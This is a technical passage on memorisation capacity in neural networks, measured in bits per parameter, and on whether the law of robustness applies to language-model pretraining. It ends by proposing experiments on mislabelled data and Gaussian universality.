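A linear classifier can fit at most about two random labels per weight, or two bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) estimates about 0.78 bits per parameter for transformers trained on random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured up to 2 bits per parameter for language-model adapters, which are small sets of added weights trained while the rest of the model stays fixed. The two experimental figures are lower bounds, because models might store more with longer or better training, and they depend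 on the architecture and the task.

Capacity measures whether a model gives the right output on the exact training inputs, while robustness depends on its output near those inputs. In the earlier example with orthogonal points, two networks of the same size both fit every label exactly but differed about tenfold in robustness.

#### Does the law of robustness apply to pretraining?

Morris and colleagues found that language models trained on real text memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then began to learn patterns that many passages share. This matters because the law of robustness applies only to models that fit noise. Text always contains something like label noise, because the preceding words rarely determine the next one.

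Large language models are trained on too much text to memorise most of this noise. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token. It cannot fit its training text exactly, so the bound for exact fitting does not apply to the text as a whole. The bound could apply to a small set of examples used for later training, because the model has enough capacity to memorise all of them.

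The experiments of Fort and of Morris and colleagues did not test the law of robustness, the effect of wrong labels, or Gaussian universality on text. Testing the law of robustness would require measuring how steeply the output changes with the embeddings in models of increasing size. The effect of wrong labels could be tested by mislabelling some film reviews and measuring how small a change to the embeddings then fools a classifier. An informative test of Gaussian universality on text embeddings would need a penalty on the weights or a loss other than the square loss, as it would for images.
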